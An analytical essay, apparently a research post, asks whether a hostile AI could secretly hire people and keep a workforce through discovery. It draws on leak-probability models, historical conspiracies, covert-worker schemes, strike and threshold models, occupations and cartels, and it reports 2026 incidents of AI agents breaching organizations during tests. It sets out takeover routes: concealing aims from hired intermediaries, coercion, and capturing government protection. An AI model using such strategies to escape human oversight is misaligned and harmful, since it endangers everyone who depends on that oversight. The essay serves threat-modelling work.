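| Informed people | Expected leaks per year (Np) | Grimes, 1 year | Simple count, 1 year | Grimes, 10 years | Simple count, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4% | 4% |
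| 100,000 | 0.41 | 29% | 34% | 97% | 98% |
| 10 million | 41 | 63% | almost 100% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |

The two versions agree for small groups but differ widely for 10 million people. φ is the probability that at least one person leaks in a year, so it can't exceed one. Grimes uses it as a rate, which limits the expected number of leaks to one per year. His formula therefore gives any group, however large, at least a 37 percent chance (e^(−1)) of getting through its first year without a leak. On the simple count, a group of 10 million has an even chance of a leak within about six days.

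About five weeks later, the journal published a correction for a different mistake. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for a constant rate of leaks on groups whose size changed. His curves for the chance of exposure in shrinking groups rose and then fell, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces tφ with the sum of φ over time, so the chance of exposure can only rise. It keeps the old definition of φ, and with it the limit of one leak per year.

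The correction matters if an AI plans to replace its workers with robots. Laying people off can slow the rise in risk, though perhaps not by much, but can't undo it, because former workers still remember what they learned. A crew of 1,000 informed people that replaced a tenth of its members each year would have about 2,000 current and former members after ten years.

### Where four in a million comes from

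The philosopher Kurtis Hagen doubts that the data can support any general estimate. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), he objects that Grimes chose three secrets that came out, although nobody knows how many others stayed secret. Choosing exposed secrets would make p too high. Grimes accepts that this might have happened, but thinks his other choices more than offset it.

The biggest of these choices is the number of people. Grimes counted every employee of the National Security Agency, though he says far fewer would have known about PRISM. If only 300 of the 30,000 had known, p would be about 100 times higher, or 409 in a million. A group of 1,000 people would then have a 34 percent chance of a leak within a year, rather than 0.4 percent.

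Hagen also draws on an objection by another philosopher, Dentith, that the people who exposed these secrets weren't conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst reported bad practice he had not taken part in at the FBI laboratory. Peter Buxtun learned about the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. They were insiders because they worked for the institutions, but N was supposed to be the number of people keeping the secret. An AI would have the same trouble with an accountant or a site manager who wasn't told the plan but was well placed to discover it.

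A commenter on the journal's website complained that three cases couldn't yield a general value when one was more than 50 times the others. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were an improvement because there had been none before.

Hagen and the commenters are right that four in a million isn't a measured constant. It might still be a reasonable low guess for people like those in the sample, but most of them worked for the American government, and many had sworn to keep secrets. An AI's employees would probably have less reason to be loyal.

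### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best evidence that a very large workforce can do its job without knowing the job's purpose. At its peak in 1944 it employed about 125,000 people. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women kept the needles on control panels within a certain range, and few of them knew that they were helping to separate uranium for the bomb. The project began in 1942, and the public learned about it in August 1945, when President Truman announced that an American plane had bombed Hiroshima.

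The Manhattan Project stayed out of public view for about three years, but at least two physicists at its Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed information to the Soviet Union. If 5,000 people understood the project's aim (a guess), Grimes's rate predicts about 0.06 leaks in three years. Two leaks would mean a rate more than 30 times higher. These leaks didn't expose the project because the Soviet Union had no wish to tell anyone. Another weakness of the model, then, is that not every leak reaches somebody who will act on it.

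An AI couldn't easily copy the conditions that helped the project. The workers knew that they were employed by the government and that the country was at war, so they had a good reason not to ask questions. The government could also censor the press and prosecute people who talked, whereas an AI in hiding would have to worry about the government discovering it.

The project does suggest that people can do more than errands without knowing what their work is for. Its workers built and ran enormous factories, and didn't know where most of what they made was sent. But it took thousands of informed scientists, engineers and officers to arrange this, and an AI would have to do much of their work itself to keep the number of informed people small.

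### Hosts for North Korean remote workers

North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to earn money under false identities. Some got remote jobs at American companies with the help of people in the United States, who received the company laptops and kept them at home so that the workers appeared to be in the country. These hosts resemble the intermediaries an AI would need, since they did a small physical job for people who could do the rest remotely.

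The details come from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) and two U.S. Department of Justice press releases, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* and *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. The two press releases cover different cases despite their nearly identical titles.

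| Host | American companies deceived | Duration | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 | "Years", until a search in October 2023 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | About 2021 to October 2024 | 108 and 92 months |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | July 2022 to August 2023 | 18 months |
| Erick Prince | More than 64, with others | June 2020 to August 2024 | 18 months |

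The groups were small. Six people in the United States, including both Wangs, shared nearly $700,000 for their part in the second scheme. By Grimes's estimate, the chance that any of six people would leak the scheme during its three and three-quarter years was roughly 1 in 11,000. Yet investigators searched eight places in October 2024 and recovered more than 70 laptops and other devices. Either one of the people involved was much more likely to talk than Grimes's rate implies, or somebody outside noticed. The Justice Department doesn't say what first alerted investigators, so we can't tell which.

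These cases also came out in one to four years partly because researchers find them through press releases, which leave out schemes nobody has discovered. According to CyberScoop, the North Korean operation is still going and has reached hundreds of Fortune 500 companies. Prince's four years suggest that a few intermediaries can stay in business for a long time. Four years would be enough for an AI that needed to buy one stock of chips, but well short of the decade Cotra thinks it might take to reach self-sufficiency.

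The employers had little reason to suspect anything, because they received ordinary work that was good enough to keep paying for. The schemes also falsely reported much of the workers' income to the tax authorities under the names of real Americans whose identities they had stolen or borrowed. An AI's suppliers and customers could also have little reason to be suspicious.

### Saboteurs recruited online

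Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its intelligence services have paid people across Europe to set fires, damage property and take photographs. Many of these recruits never met the person who hired them. Notes from Poland's *Poland is primary focus of Russian sabotage finds international report* (2026) reports that two research organizations, ICCT and GLOBSEC, counted 151 incidents and identified 172 perpetrators in the four years to February 2026.

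An earlier version of the count had 110 incidents and 131 perpetrators. DW reports that most were recruited online, particularly through Telegram, and that money was the decisive motive. At least 35 had a criminal past. The researchers listed 89 acts as successful and 21 as foiled, but thought the true number of foiled plots was much higher because intelligence services keep many of them quiet. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that also found more plots had been stopped than had succeeded. The FT noted that amateurs are cheap, but less competent and worse at keeping secrets.

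Police can break up a small group quickly. In March 2025, three Ukrainian men in Germany sent two parcels containing GPS trackers. Prosecutors believed the parcels were a test for later ones that would catch fire. Police arrested the men in May. Simsek (2026), in *Ukrainian man sentenced in Germany over alleged Russian sabotage plot*, reports that a court in Stuttgart convicted one of them in August 2026 and acquitted the other two.

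An electrician working for an AI would probably take longer to attract attention than a saboteur would. Police would investigate a burned warehouse, and intelligence services across Europe were already looking for Russian recruits, but a working transformer gives no one a reason to investigate. The sabotage cases are therefore a poor guide to how soon someone would report an employer that offered legal work.

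Some Ukrainian refugees recruited for sabotage don't realize they are working for Moscow, according to the British think tank RUSI, cited in Babel's *FT*. Others understand the job but don't report it. A recruit in Poland said he changed his mind about setting fire to a paint warehouse, but instead of reporting his contact, he planned to deceive him with a photo of a different burned building. According to *TAJNI RAT RUSIJE U EVROPI Ovako regrutuju ljude za najgore sabotaže*, in the Serbian tabloid Kurir, police arrested him at a bus station before he could leave the country.

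Arresting the recruits hasn't stopped the employer either. In October 2026, *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) still described the same kind of recruitment. Russia can replace recruits it never intended to keep, but an AI would lose much more if it had to replace a trained chip technician.

### Rewards and the fear of prosecution

Good pay gives a worker who suspects the employer a reason to keep quiet, especially if the wage includes a premium for loyalty, but a reward for reporting can outweigh it. The American government offers up to $5 million for information that disrupts North Korea's illegal finances, including information about eight fugitives from the Wang case. Knoot made $15,100 from hosting laptops for about a year. Even a 1 percent chance of the full reward would have been worth $50,000, assuming the government would pay someone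 who had taken part.

Rewards work best when several people know the secret, because each of them can worry that another will report first. Competition authorities use this worry against price-fixing companies by not prosecuting the first one to confess. If 1,000 workers knew an AI employer's secret, each would have 999 possible rivals for the reward.

Fear of prosecution can make a worker more or less likely to report. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines who would be guilty if an AI agent hired people to commit parts of a crime. Under English law, a person who commits the physical act without knowing it is part of a crime is usually an innocent agent. In an old case Krook describes, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, who didn't know about the poison.

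An AI can't be guilty in the husband's place, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. The hired worker's guilt would still depend on what the worker knew. A worker who suspected a crime and chose not to ask might be guilty through wilful ignorance.

A worker who has just discovered the truth about the employer has a good reason to report it at once, since they are innocent so far and would become guilty by carrying on. A worker who has had suspicions for a year has more to fear from an investigation and may prefer to leave quietly. Krook proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for hired workers where the risks are common knowledge. That might make people more careful about taking strange jobs, but it could also stop them from reporting a job they had already done. Protecting anyone who came forward promptly would reduce that problem.

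Legal protection doesn't always help much. Thomas Drake, an employee of the National Security Agency, told Congress about the agency's surveillance and later went to a newspaper reporter, and the government prosecuted him. An AI in hiding couldn't prosecute anyone, but a worker who accused a respectable company might still fear losing the job, getting sued or not finding other work in the industry.

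### Reports that nobody acts on

Grimes assumes that one leak exposes a secret, but earlier attempts to expose two of his three examples had failed. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the telephone company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported the allegation and Congress took an interest, but little changed until Edward Snowden released documents in 2013. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he had proof.

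Buxtun also had to try repeatedly before the public learned about the Tuskegee study in 1972. People had raised ethical concerns since the mid-1960s. A group that included Bill Jenkins, another Public Health Service employee, wrote an editorial and sent it to The New York Times and The Washington Post, but nothing happened.

Somebody who reported a hostile AI employer might have an even harder time, because the accusation sounds far-fetched and each worker would have only a small part of the evidence. A grid technician might have some odd messages and a payment from an unfamiliar company. A bank might have a file on the same company, and a supplier might have canceled the company's order. Together, this evidence could be convincing, but only if it all reached the same investigator.

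Delaying exposure could be enough for the AI. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. About seven years passed between Klein's allegation and Snowden's documents. If the first credible report about an AI employer had no effect for that long, the AI would have most of the ten years that Cotra thinks it might need to stop depending on people.

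## Would the workforce stay after the employer was discovered?

The machines could keep running after people discovered that the employer was an AI, but each technician at the power stations and chip plants would have to decide whether to go to work the day after the news broke.

### Each worker's choice

A worker who had just learned that a hostile AI was behind the job would probably think about five things:

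- Pay. The wage is worth something only if it keeps arriving, and the worker may have other job offers.
- Fear. The AI might threaten people who leave, and angry neighbors might threaten people who stay.
- Belief in the employer. Some workers might think the accusation was false, or that the AI was going to win and would reward those who had helped it.
- Legal penalty. Someone who was innocent before the news could become guilty by carrying on.
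- Other workers. A plant may close if too many people leave, and prosecutors can deal with ten people more easily than with ten million.

Suppose a technician earns $150,000 a year from the AI and could earn $100,000 elsewhere. She sees a 90 percent chance that her pay will keep coming and a 5 percent chance of a prosecution that would cost her $200,000. Staying is then worth

0.9 × $150,000 − 0.05 × $200,000 = $125,000

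so she stays. Now suppose half of her colleagues leave. She lowers the chance of getting paid to 60 percent and raises the chance of prosecution to 20 percent. Staying is now worth only $50,000, so she leaves too. (The numbers are invented.)

This calculation leaves out fear and belief, which could easily outweigh the money. A technician who thought the AI meant to kill her children wouldn't stay for $125,000. But the calculation does show why one can't predict what a workforce will do by asking each person separately.

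### Granovetter's hundred people

The standard model of such choices comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must do something before that person will. His main example is a riot, but he also applies the idea to strikes, where being one of only a few strikers is risky, especially for people who are easy to fire.

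His example has 100 people, who here can be workers deciding whether to leave. One has a threshold of 0 and will leave even if nobody else does. The others have thresholds of 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The first person's departure is enough for the second to leave, those two departures are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 have gone.

Suppose the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2. The person whose threshold is 0 still leaves, but everyone else is waiting for at least two departures, so nobody else leaves. An observer might call the original workforce rebellious and the new one loyal, although they differ by one person. If the person who left had had a threshold of 1 instead of 0, nobody would have left.

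In general, let r(t) be the share of workers who have left by step t, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r.

Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a normal distribution with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people out of 100 act, but just above 12.2, nearly all of them do. An AI that knew its workers' average willingness to leave from a survey could therefore still be badly wrong about how many would go.

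Friendships can change the result as well. A worker with a threshold of 50 percent won't leave when 48 out of 100 people have left. But suppose 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of those friends have left, and she counts each friend twice. To her it looks as if 63 out of 120 have left, or 52.5 percent, so she leaves too.

Real people don't follow exact thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced them with a probability of acting,

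p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of people already acting, and m is how closely people stick to their thresholds. One might expect this to make the outcome harder to predict. In their simulations it did the opposite, particularly in large groups, because a few chance departures can fill a gap like the missing threshold of 1.

Chance can also start a mass exit when nobody is willing to leave first. Suppose every worker in a large plant has a threshold of 10 percent. In Granovetter's model they all stay, because nobody will go first. With m = 0.2, one of the values that Macy and Evtushenko used, about 12 percent leave in the first round anyway. That exceeds everyone's threshold, so nearly all the others soon follow. If the thresholds were 20 percent instead, only about 2 percent would leave at first, and the total would settle just below 4 percent.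 So the outcome for a workforce of thousands probably doesn't depend on one person, the way it does in Granovetter's example of a hundred people, but the workforce can still have a tipping point.

### Why either outcome could last

Suppose 5 percent of workers would leave whatever happened and 20 percent would never leave. The remaining 75 percent have thresholds spread evenly between 30 and 50 percent. (These shares are invented too.)

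After discovery, the first 5 percent leave. That isn't enough to make anyone else leave, so the plant keeps running with 95 percent of its staff. But if a missed payday drives out 40 percent of the workers at once, the share who would rather be out becomes 42.5 percent. As more people leave, that share rises to about 52 percent and then to 80 percent, where it stops because the remaining workers would never leave.

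The tipping point in this example is about 39 percent. If the missed payday had driven out 38 percent, nobody else would have followed, and some of those who left might have wanted to come back. Both 5 percent and 80 percent are stable, since a few more people leaving or returning wouldn't start a new wave. The size of the first shock determines which one the workforce reaches. The authorities would therefore do better to act against many sites on the same day than one at a time, because slow closures would give the AI time to replace people.

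### The case for collapse

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that rulers have no power of their own. They need people to obey them, to supply skills and materials, and to punish anyone who refuses. People obey for many reasons, including habit, fear, self-interest and a sense of duty, and if they stop, the ruler can do little about it. An AI without robots fits this description better than any dictator, since a dictator can at least use force himself.

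Sharp's argument is weaker on how many people have to refuse. A ruler can survive a great deal of disobedience if the people who disobey aren't the ones he needs. Strikes by power and chip workers show how much this matters:

- French power workers striking over pensions in January 2023 reduced the country's electricity supply by several gigawatts on some days, or roughly a tenth of the total at most.
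- In May 1974, a strike against the power-sharing government of Northern Ireland cut electricity output so far that much of industry stopped. The British government concluded that soldiers couldn't run the power stations without the engineers. The power-sharing government collapsed after two weeks.
- When Samsung's largest union went on strike in July 2024, it counted about 6,500 strikers, a small part of the company's South Korean workforce. Samsung reported no disruption to production.

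The Northern Irish strike is the strongest evidence for collapse, because a fairly small group of skilled people achieved it and the army couldn't replace them. However, intimidation kept many people at home in the first days, so the walkout wasn't purely voluntary. The Samsung strike is weak evidence that a chip plant could run without its workers, since most of them kept working.

The French strikers also wanted their employer to survive and pay them better pensions. Workers who wanted their employer to fail would have no reason to keep most of the power on.

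Frozen pay would probably cause trouble more slowly than a strike. During the American government shutdown of 2018–19, most air traffic controllers worked for 35 days without pay. On the last day, the absence of a few controllers briefly halted flights into New York's LaGuardia airport. The controllers had good reason to expect back pay because the government had always paid it after earlier shutdowns. An AI whose accounts a court had frozen couldn't give its workers an equally believable assurance that they would be paid.

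The authorities could also close sites, whatever the workers wanted. Suppose the AI needed 50 sites that had no substitutes, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of staying open. The chance that all 50 would stay open is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because one government might protect or close many sites together, but the AI would still lose something it needed if even one site closed.

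An AI that bought everything as an ordinary customer could lose its supplies even if every worker stayed in their job. Its suppliers could cut it off and go on serving their other customers, so governments wouldn't have to close a power station or chip plant that everyone else also needed, which they would hesitate to do.

### Factories under occupation

The best historical case that the workforce would stay comes from the political scientist Peter Liberman. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), he studied the German occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet economic relations with Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. He also thought that a more developed economy is easier to exploit, because it gives the occupier more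 ways to apply pressure and the population more reasons to cooperate.

Occupied France is the clearest example. The economists Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, give these figures for its payments to Germany:

| Year | Payments as a share of French GDP |
|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 36.9% |
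| 1943 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 27.9% |

The shares are probably somewhat too high, because the GDP figures miss much of the black market. They also leave out what Germany seized without compensation.

Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation actually cost. The French central bank credited the money to a German account, and Germany used it to buy French goods. The French government covered the payments with roughly equal parts taxes, bonds and newly created money. Germany also set an exchange rate that made French goods cheap for Germany.

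Most French workers therefore never had to decide whether to take a job with Germany. They went to the same factory as before, and a French employer paid them in francs. White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* attributes the steady flow of resources to Germany to two causes: the political and economic elite collaborated, and most of the population acquiesced. Occhino and his colleagues add that many French leaders thought collaboration was a lesser evil than violent seizure.

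An AI that controlled a government could copy this arrangement by leaving companies and their managers in place, taxing the population, and buying what it needed with the revenue. Workers would then have to give up a familiar job to resist, and many might see no connection between their shift at the power station and the AI's plans.

The French economy did shrink under the occupation. Occhino and colleagues cite Liberman's view that the decline was caused by a shortage of raw materials, not by workers' resistance. Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that Germany took 92 percent of France's oil and cut off 40 percent of its coal, and that adults were down to 1,500 calories a day. If Liberman is right, the occupiers could rely on French workers more than on the supply of materials.

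*Vassals can be good for you*, a 1996 review in Times Higher Education, describes his answer as firm but so heavily qualified that it is almost abstract. One of his conditions is that the occupier must be willing to use force, and the comparison with an AI is weakest on this point. Germany had soldiers and secret police in France, and it used forced labor as well as hired workers. According to Wilson Quarterly, prisoners of war and conscripts sent to German factories made up about a tenth of the French labor force. An AI with no robots would have to hire its soldiers and police too, and each of them would face the same choice as the technicians.

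French workers could also hope to outlive the occupation. An AI that needed people only until robots replaced them couldn't easily offer that hope to anyone who understood the plan. Workers who expected to die once they were no longer useful would have a strong reason to stop work early, while stopping could still do some damage. The AI might promise to let them live, but they couldn't enforce the promise.

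A government might draw workers away from the AI by paying them to stay at home. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, the German government paid workers there not to cooperate. It printed much of the money, which worsened already severe inflation, and gave up in September. A rich government today could afford a smaller version. Paying 100,000 technicians $100,000 each would cost $10 billion a year. Paying 10 million people the same amount would cost $1 trillion a year, and the government would also need to replace the workers who keep hospitals supplied with power.

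### How cartels replace their members

Mexico's drug cartels keep a large workforce even though they have no territory as secure as occupied France and the state arrests thousands of their members every year. *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, Science, 2023) estimates that the cartels grew from 115,000 members in 2012 to 175,000 in 2022, which would make them the country's fifth-largest employer. Of the 285,000 people who belonged to a cartel at some point in those ten years, about 18 percent were dead by the end and 20 percent were in prison.

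The cartels survive by recruiting. In 2021 they took in an estimated 19,300 people, lost 6,500 in fights with one another and lost 5,700 to arrest. A simple formula shows how recruitment and losses determine the size of a workforce. If R people join each year and a fraction a of the members leaves, the size stops changing when R = aN, so

steady-state size N = R/a

The cartels lost about 7 percent of their members a year to killings and arrests. At that rate, 19,300 recruits a year could eventually sustain about 276,000 members. This estimate is rough because, in the study's model, recruitment isn't fixed. It grows in proportion to a cartel's size, as members bring in friends and relatives, and large cartels also lose people to infighting and dropouts.

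Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. Prieto-Curiel and his colleagues say the cartels would have collapsed if they had recruited fewer than about 350 to 370 people a week. But the cartels gained about 7,000 members in a year when they recruited 19,300 people, or 371 a week. Replacing only the dead and the arrested would have taken about 235 recruits a week. Either dropouts are more common than the yearly totals suggest, or the cartels could have survived with fewer recruits than the researchers claim.

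The data are also indirect. The researchers assumed that cartel members make up 10 percent of the people killed or missing in Mexico and 5 percent of those sent to prison, and used these shares to estimate total membership. Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, criticizes this starting point and objects that the phrase "the only way" in the original title implicitly excuses a government that leaves the cartels alone. Prieto-Curiel accepts that nobody will ever take a census of cartels to check the result. The cartels' exact size is therefore doubtful, but there is little doubt that they have replaced very heavy losses for years.

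Cartels don't seem to pay much, either. Mexican authorities reportedly found payroll records after soldiers killed the cartel leader known as El Mencho in February 2026. According to Zissis, in *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico*, lookouts earned as little as $140 a week and gunmen about $225, while the minimum wage was about $90. Prieto-Curiel, whom Zissis interviewed, says recruits also get food, transport and a sense of belonging. An AI could offer a much larger raise for a much safer job. But cartels also force some people to join, so their pay doesn't show what it would take to attract as many volunteers.

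Judging by the study's policy results, arrests would be a poor way to break up an AI's workforce. In the simulations, doubling the rate of arrests still left the cartels 6 percent larger in 2027 than in 2022, while halving recruitment made them 11 percent smaller. Even with no recruitment, violence would take three years to fall back to its 2012 level. A government facing an AI employer would therefore probably achieve more by blocking its payments and job advertisements than by arresting its electricians, whom everyone else would also find hard to replace.

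### When recruits need training

A cartel can put a new lookout to work almost at once, but a grid technician may need three years of training. Suppose an AI could somehow recruit 45,000 people a year, the number who entered American energy apprenticeships in 2024. Suppose also that trainees leave at the same rate as everyone else.

| Share leaving each year | Steady-state workforce | Workers with three years of training |
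|---|---|---|
| 7% | 643,000 | 517,000 |
| 20% | 225,000 | 115,000 |
| 50% | 90,000 | 11,000 |

At the cartels' loss rate, most of the workforce is fully trained. If half of the workers leave every year, only one recruit in eight finishes the training, and the AI has 11,000 trained people after many years of recruiting 45,000 a year. A cartel could tolerate a high loss rate that would ruin a power company. The AI would also need people to teach the beginners while its experienced staff were leaving.

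Cartels are easy to staff, but they are also hard to find. Their members can move to another house, and Prieto-Curiel estimates that about 99 percent of crimes in Mexico have no consequences for the person responsible. Unlike a cartel, a chip plant can't move, and the police know where it is. So the cartels show that people will keep taking dangerous, illegal jobs for modest pay, but they are poor evidence that an AI could keep a fixed industrial site running if the state opposed it.

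### Why a government might protect the AI

The state might not want to stop the AI, though. A government that depends on an AI for its army or economic growth has a reason to doubt evidence against the AI, and so does a company that earns most of its revenue from one.

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable AIs while a Chinese rival tries to catch up, and each government worries that slowing down would let the other win. In one of the two endings, called the race ending, the American government lets OpenBrain's AI oversee a rapid industrial expansion in special economic zones, where people build factories and robots for it. The AI is secretly hostile and kills nearly everyone once it no longer needs them.

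The workers in that ending never face the choice described above. Their government approves of the work, the pay is legal, and nobody with authority tells them to stop, so quitting would seem odd. Cotra cites *AI 2027* as an example of an AI that manipulates people into building what it needs. In that scenario, the AI mainly manipulates the people in charge, who then provide the workforce.

China's arrangement in the story is more coercive. The government sends more than 80 percent of new AI chips to a development zone at a nuclear power plant and builds secure housing there for researchers, who will eventually move in. People living in such a zone can't leave as easily as a contractor who can find another job in the same city.

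*AI 2027* is a story, so it doesn't show how likely any of this is. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it says its forecasts become much less certain after 2026. But the motive it describes is realistic. Pierre Cathala, who became finance minister of occupied France in 1942, was still defending the trade agreement with Germany in December 1943. He claimed that Germany would one day repay its debts and that the agreement kept production in France. By then, France was sending more than half of its measured GDP to Germany.

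If a government protected the AI, courts would enforce its contracts, banks would process its payments, and workers would have no legal penalty to fear. But the AI would then depend on that government, and a new president, a lost election or a falling-out between allies could end the protection. A rival country would also have its own reasons to attack the sites.

### After the break-ins of 2026

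Companies and governments had some practice responding to misbehaving AIs in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September, after more incidents, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved a release planned for October. Anthropic also responded by stopping some of its riskier training for several weeks. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into the whole industry, although Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. President Trump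 promised never to "stifle" AI.

These events are some evidence against both complete toleration and a general shutdown. The companies lost time and probably money by pausing, but they paused only particular kinds of work, and the government didn't order the industry to stop.

Cases of AI agents misbehaving provide almost no evidence about whether a workforce would stay with an openly hostile AI. The agents weren't paying anyone's wages. They belonged to companies that could switch them off, and most of the misbehavior happened during tests and training. Data center technicians kept the same human employer and contract afterward, and had no reason to fear prosecution for going to work. A better test would need an AI that paid people itself, a public order to stop working for it, and workers who believed that it meant them harm. Ideally nobody would run that test, but researchers could survey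 power and chip workers about what they would do and how much it would depend on their colleagues.

### When a thousand people are enough

All of this assumes that the AI needs most of its workers. If it needs very few, a mass exit may not matter. Suppose 10 million people work for the AI and one in 1,000 would stay whatever happened, out of belief, fear or greed. Then 10,000 people would remain. That is far too few if the AI needs 10 million workers, but if robots do nearly everything and 1,000 people can do the rest, it is ten times as many as the AI needs.

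Cotra worries that if the AI needed only thousands or hundreds of workers, a few coerced people or willing helpers might be enough. Sharp's theory is little reassurance in that case, because the AI would still have enough help even if nearly everyone refused to cooperate.

The people who stayed might have the wrong skills, however. If a specialty has only 500 experts in the world, like those in Stross's argument, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of staying, there is a 61 percent chance that none will. An AI that depended on dozens of such specialties would almost certainly be left with no experts in some of them. To get by with a thousand loyal people, it would need robots or its own knowledge to cover whatever they couldn't do, or it would have to choose and train them well before discovery.

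Coercion would also require some willing workers, because without armed robots the AI would need people to guard those who want to leave. Holding a few hundred people at one site is much more plausible than holding a million across many countries, but each captive in the smaller group would be harder to replace and would have better opportunities for sabotage.

The AI and its workers might not know when the number had become small enough. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and people still do a few tasks. Nobody would be sure how hard those last people were to replace. The workers might give up a chance to stop the AI because they thought a strike was pointless, or the AI might let them go while it still needed them.
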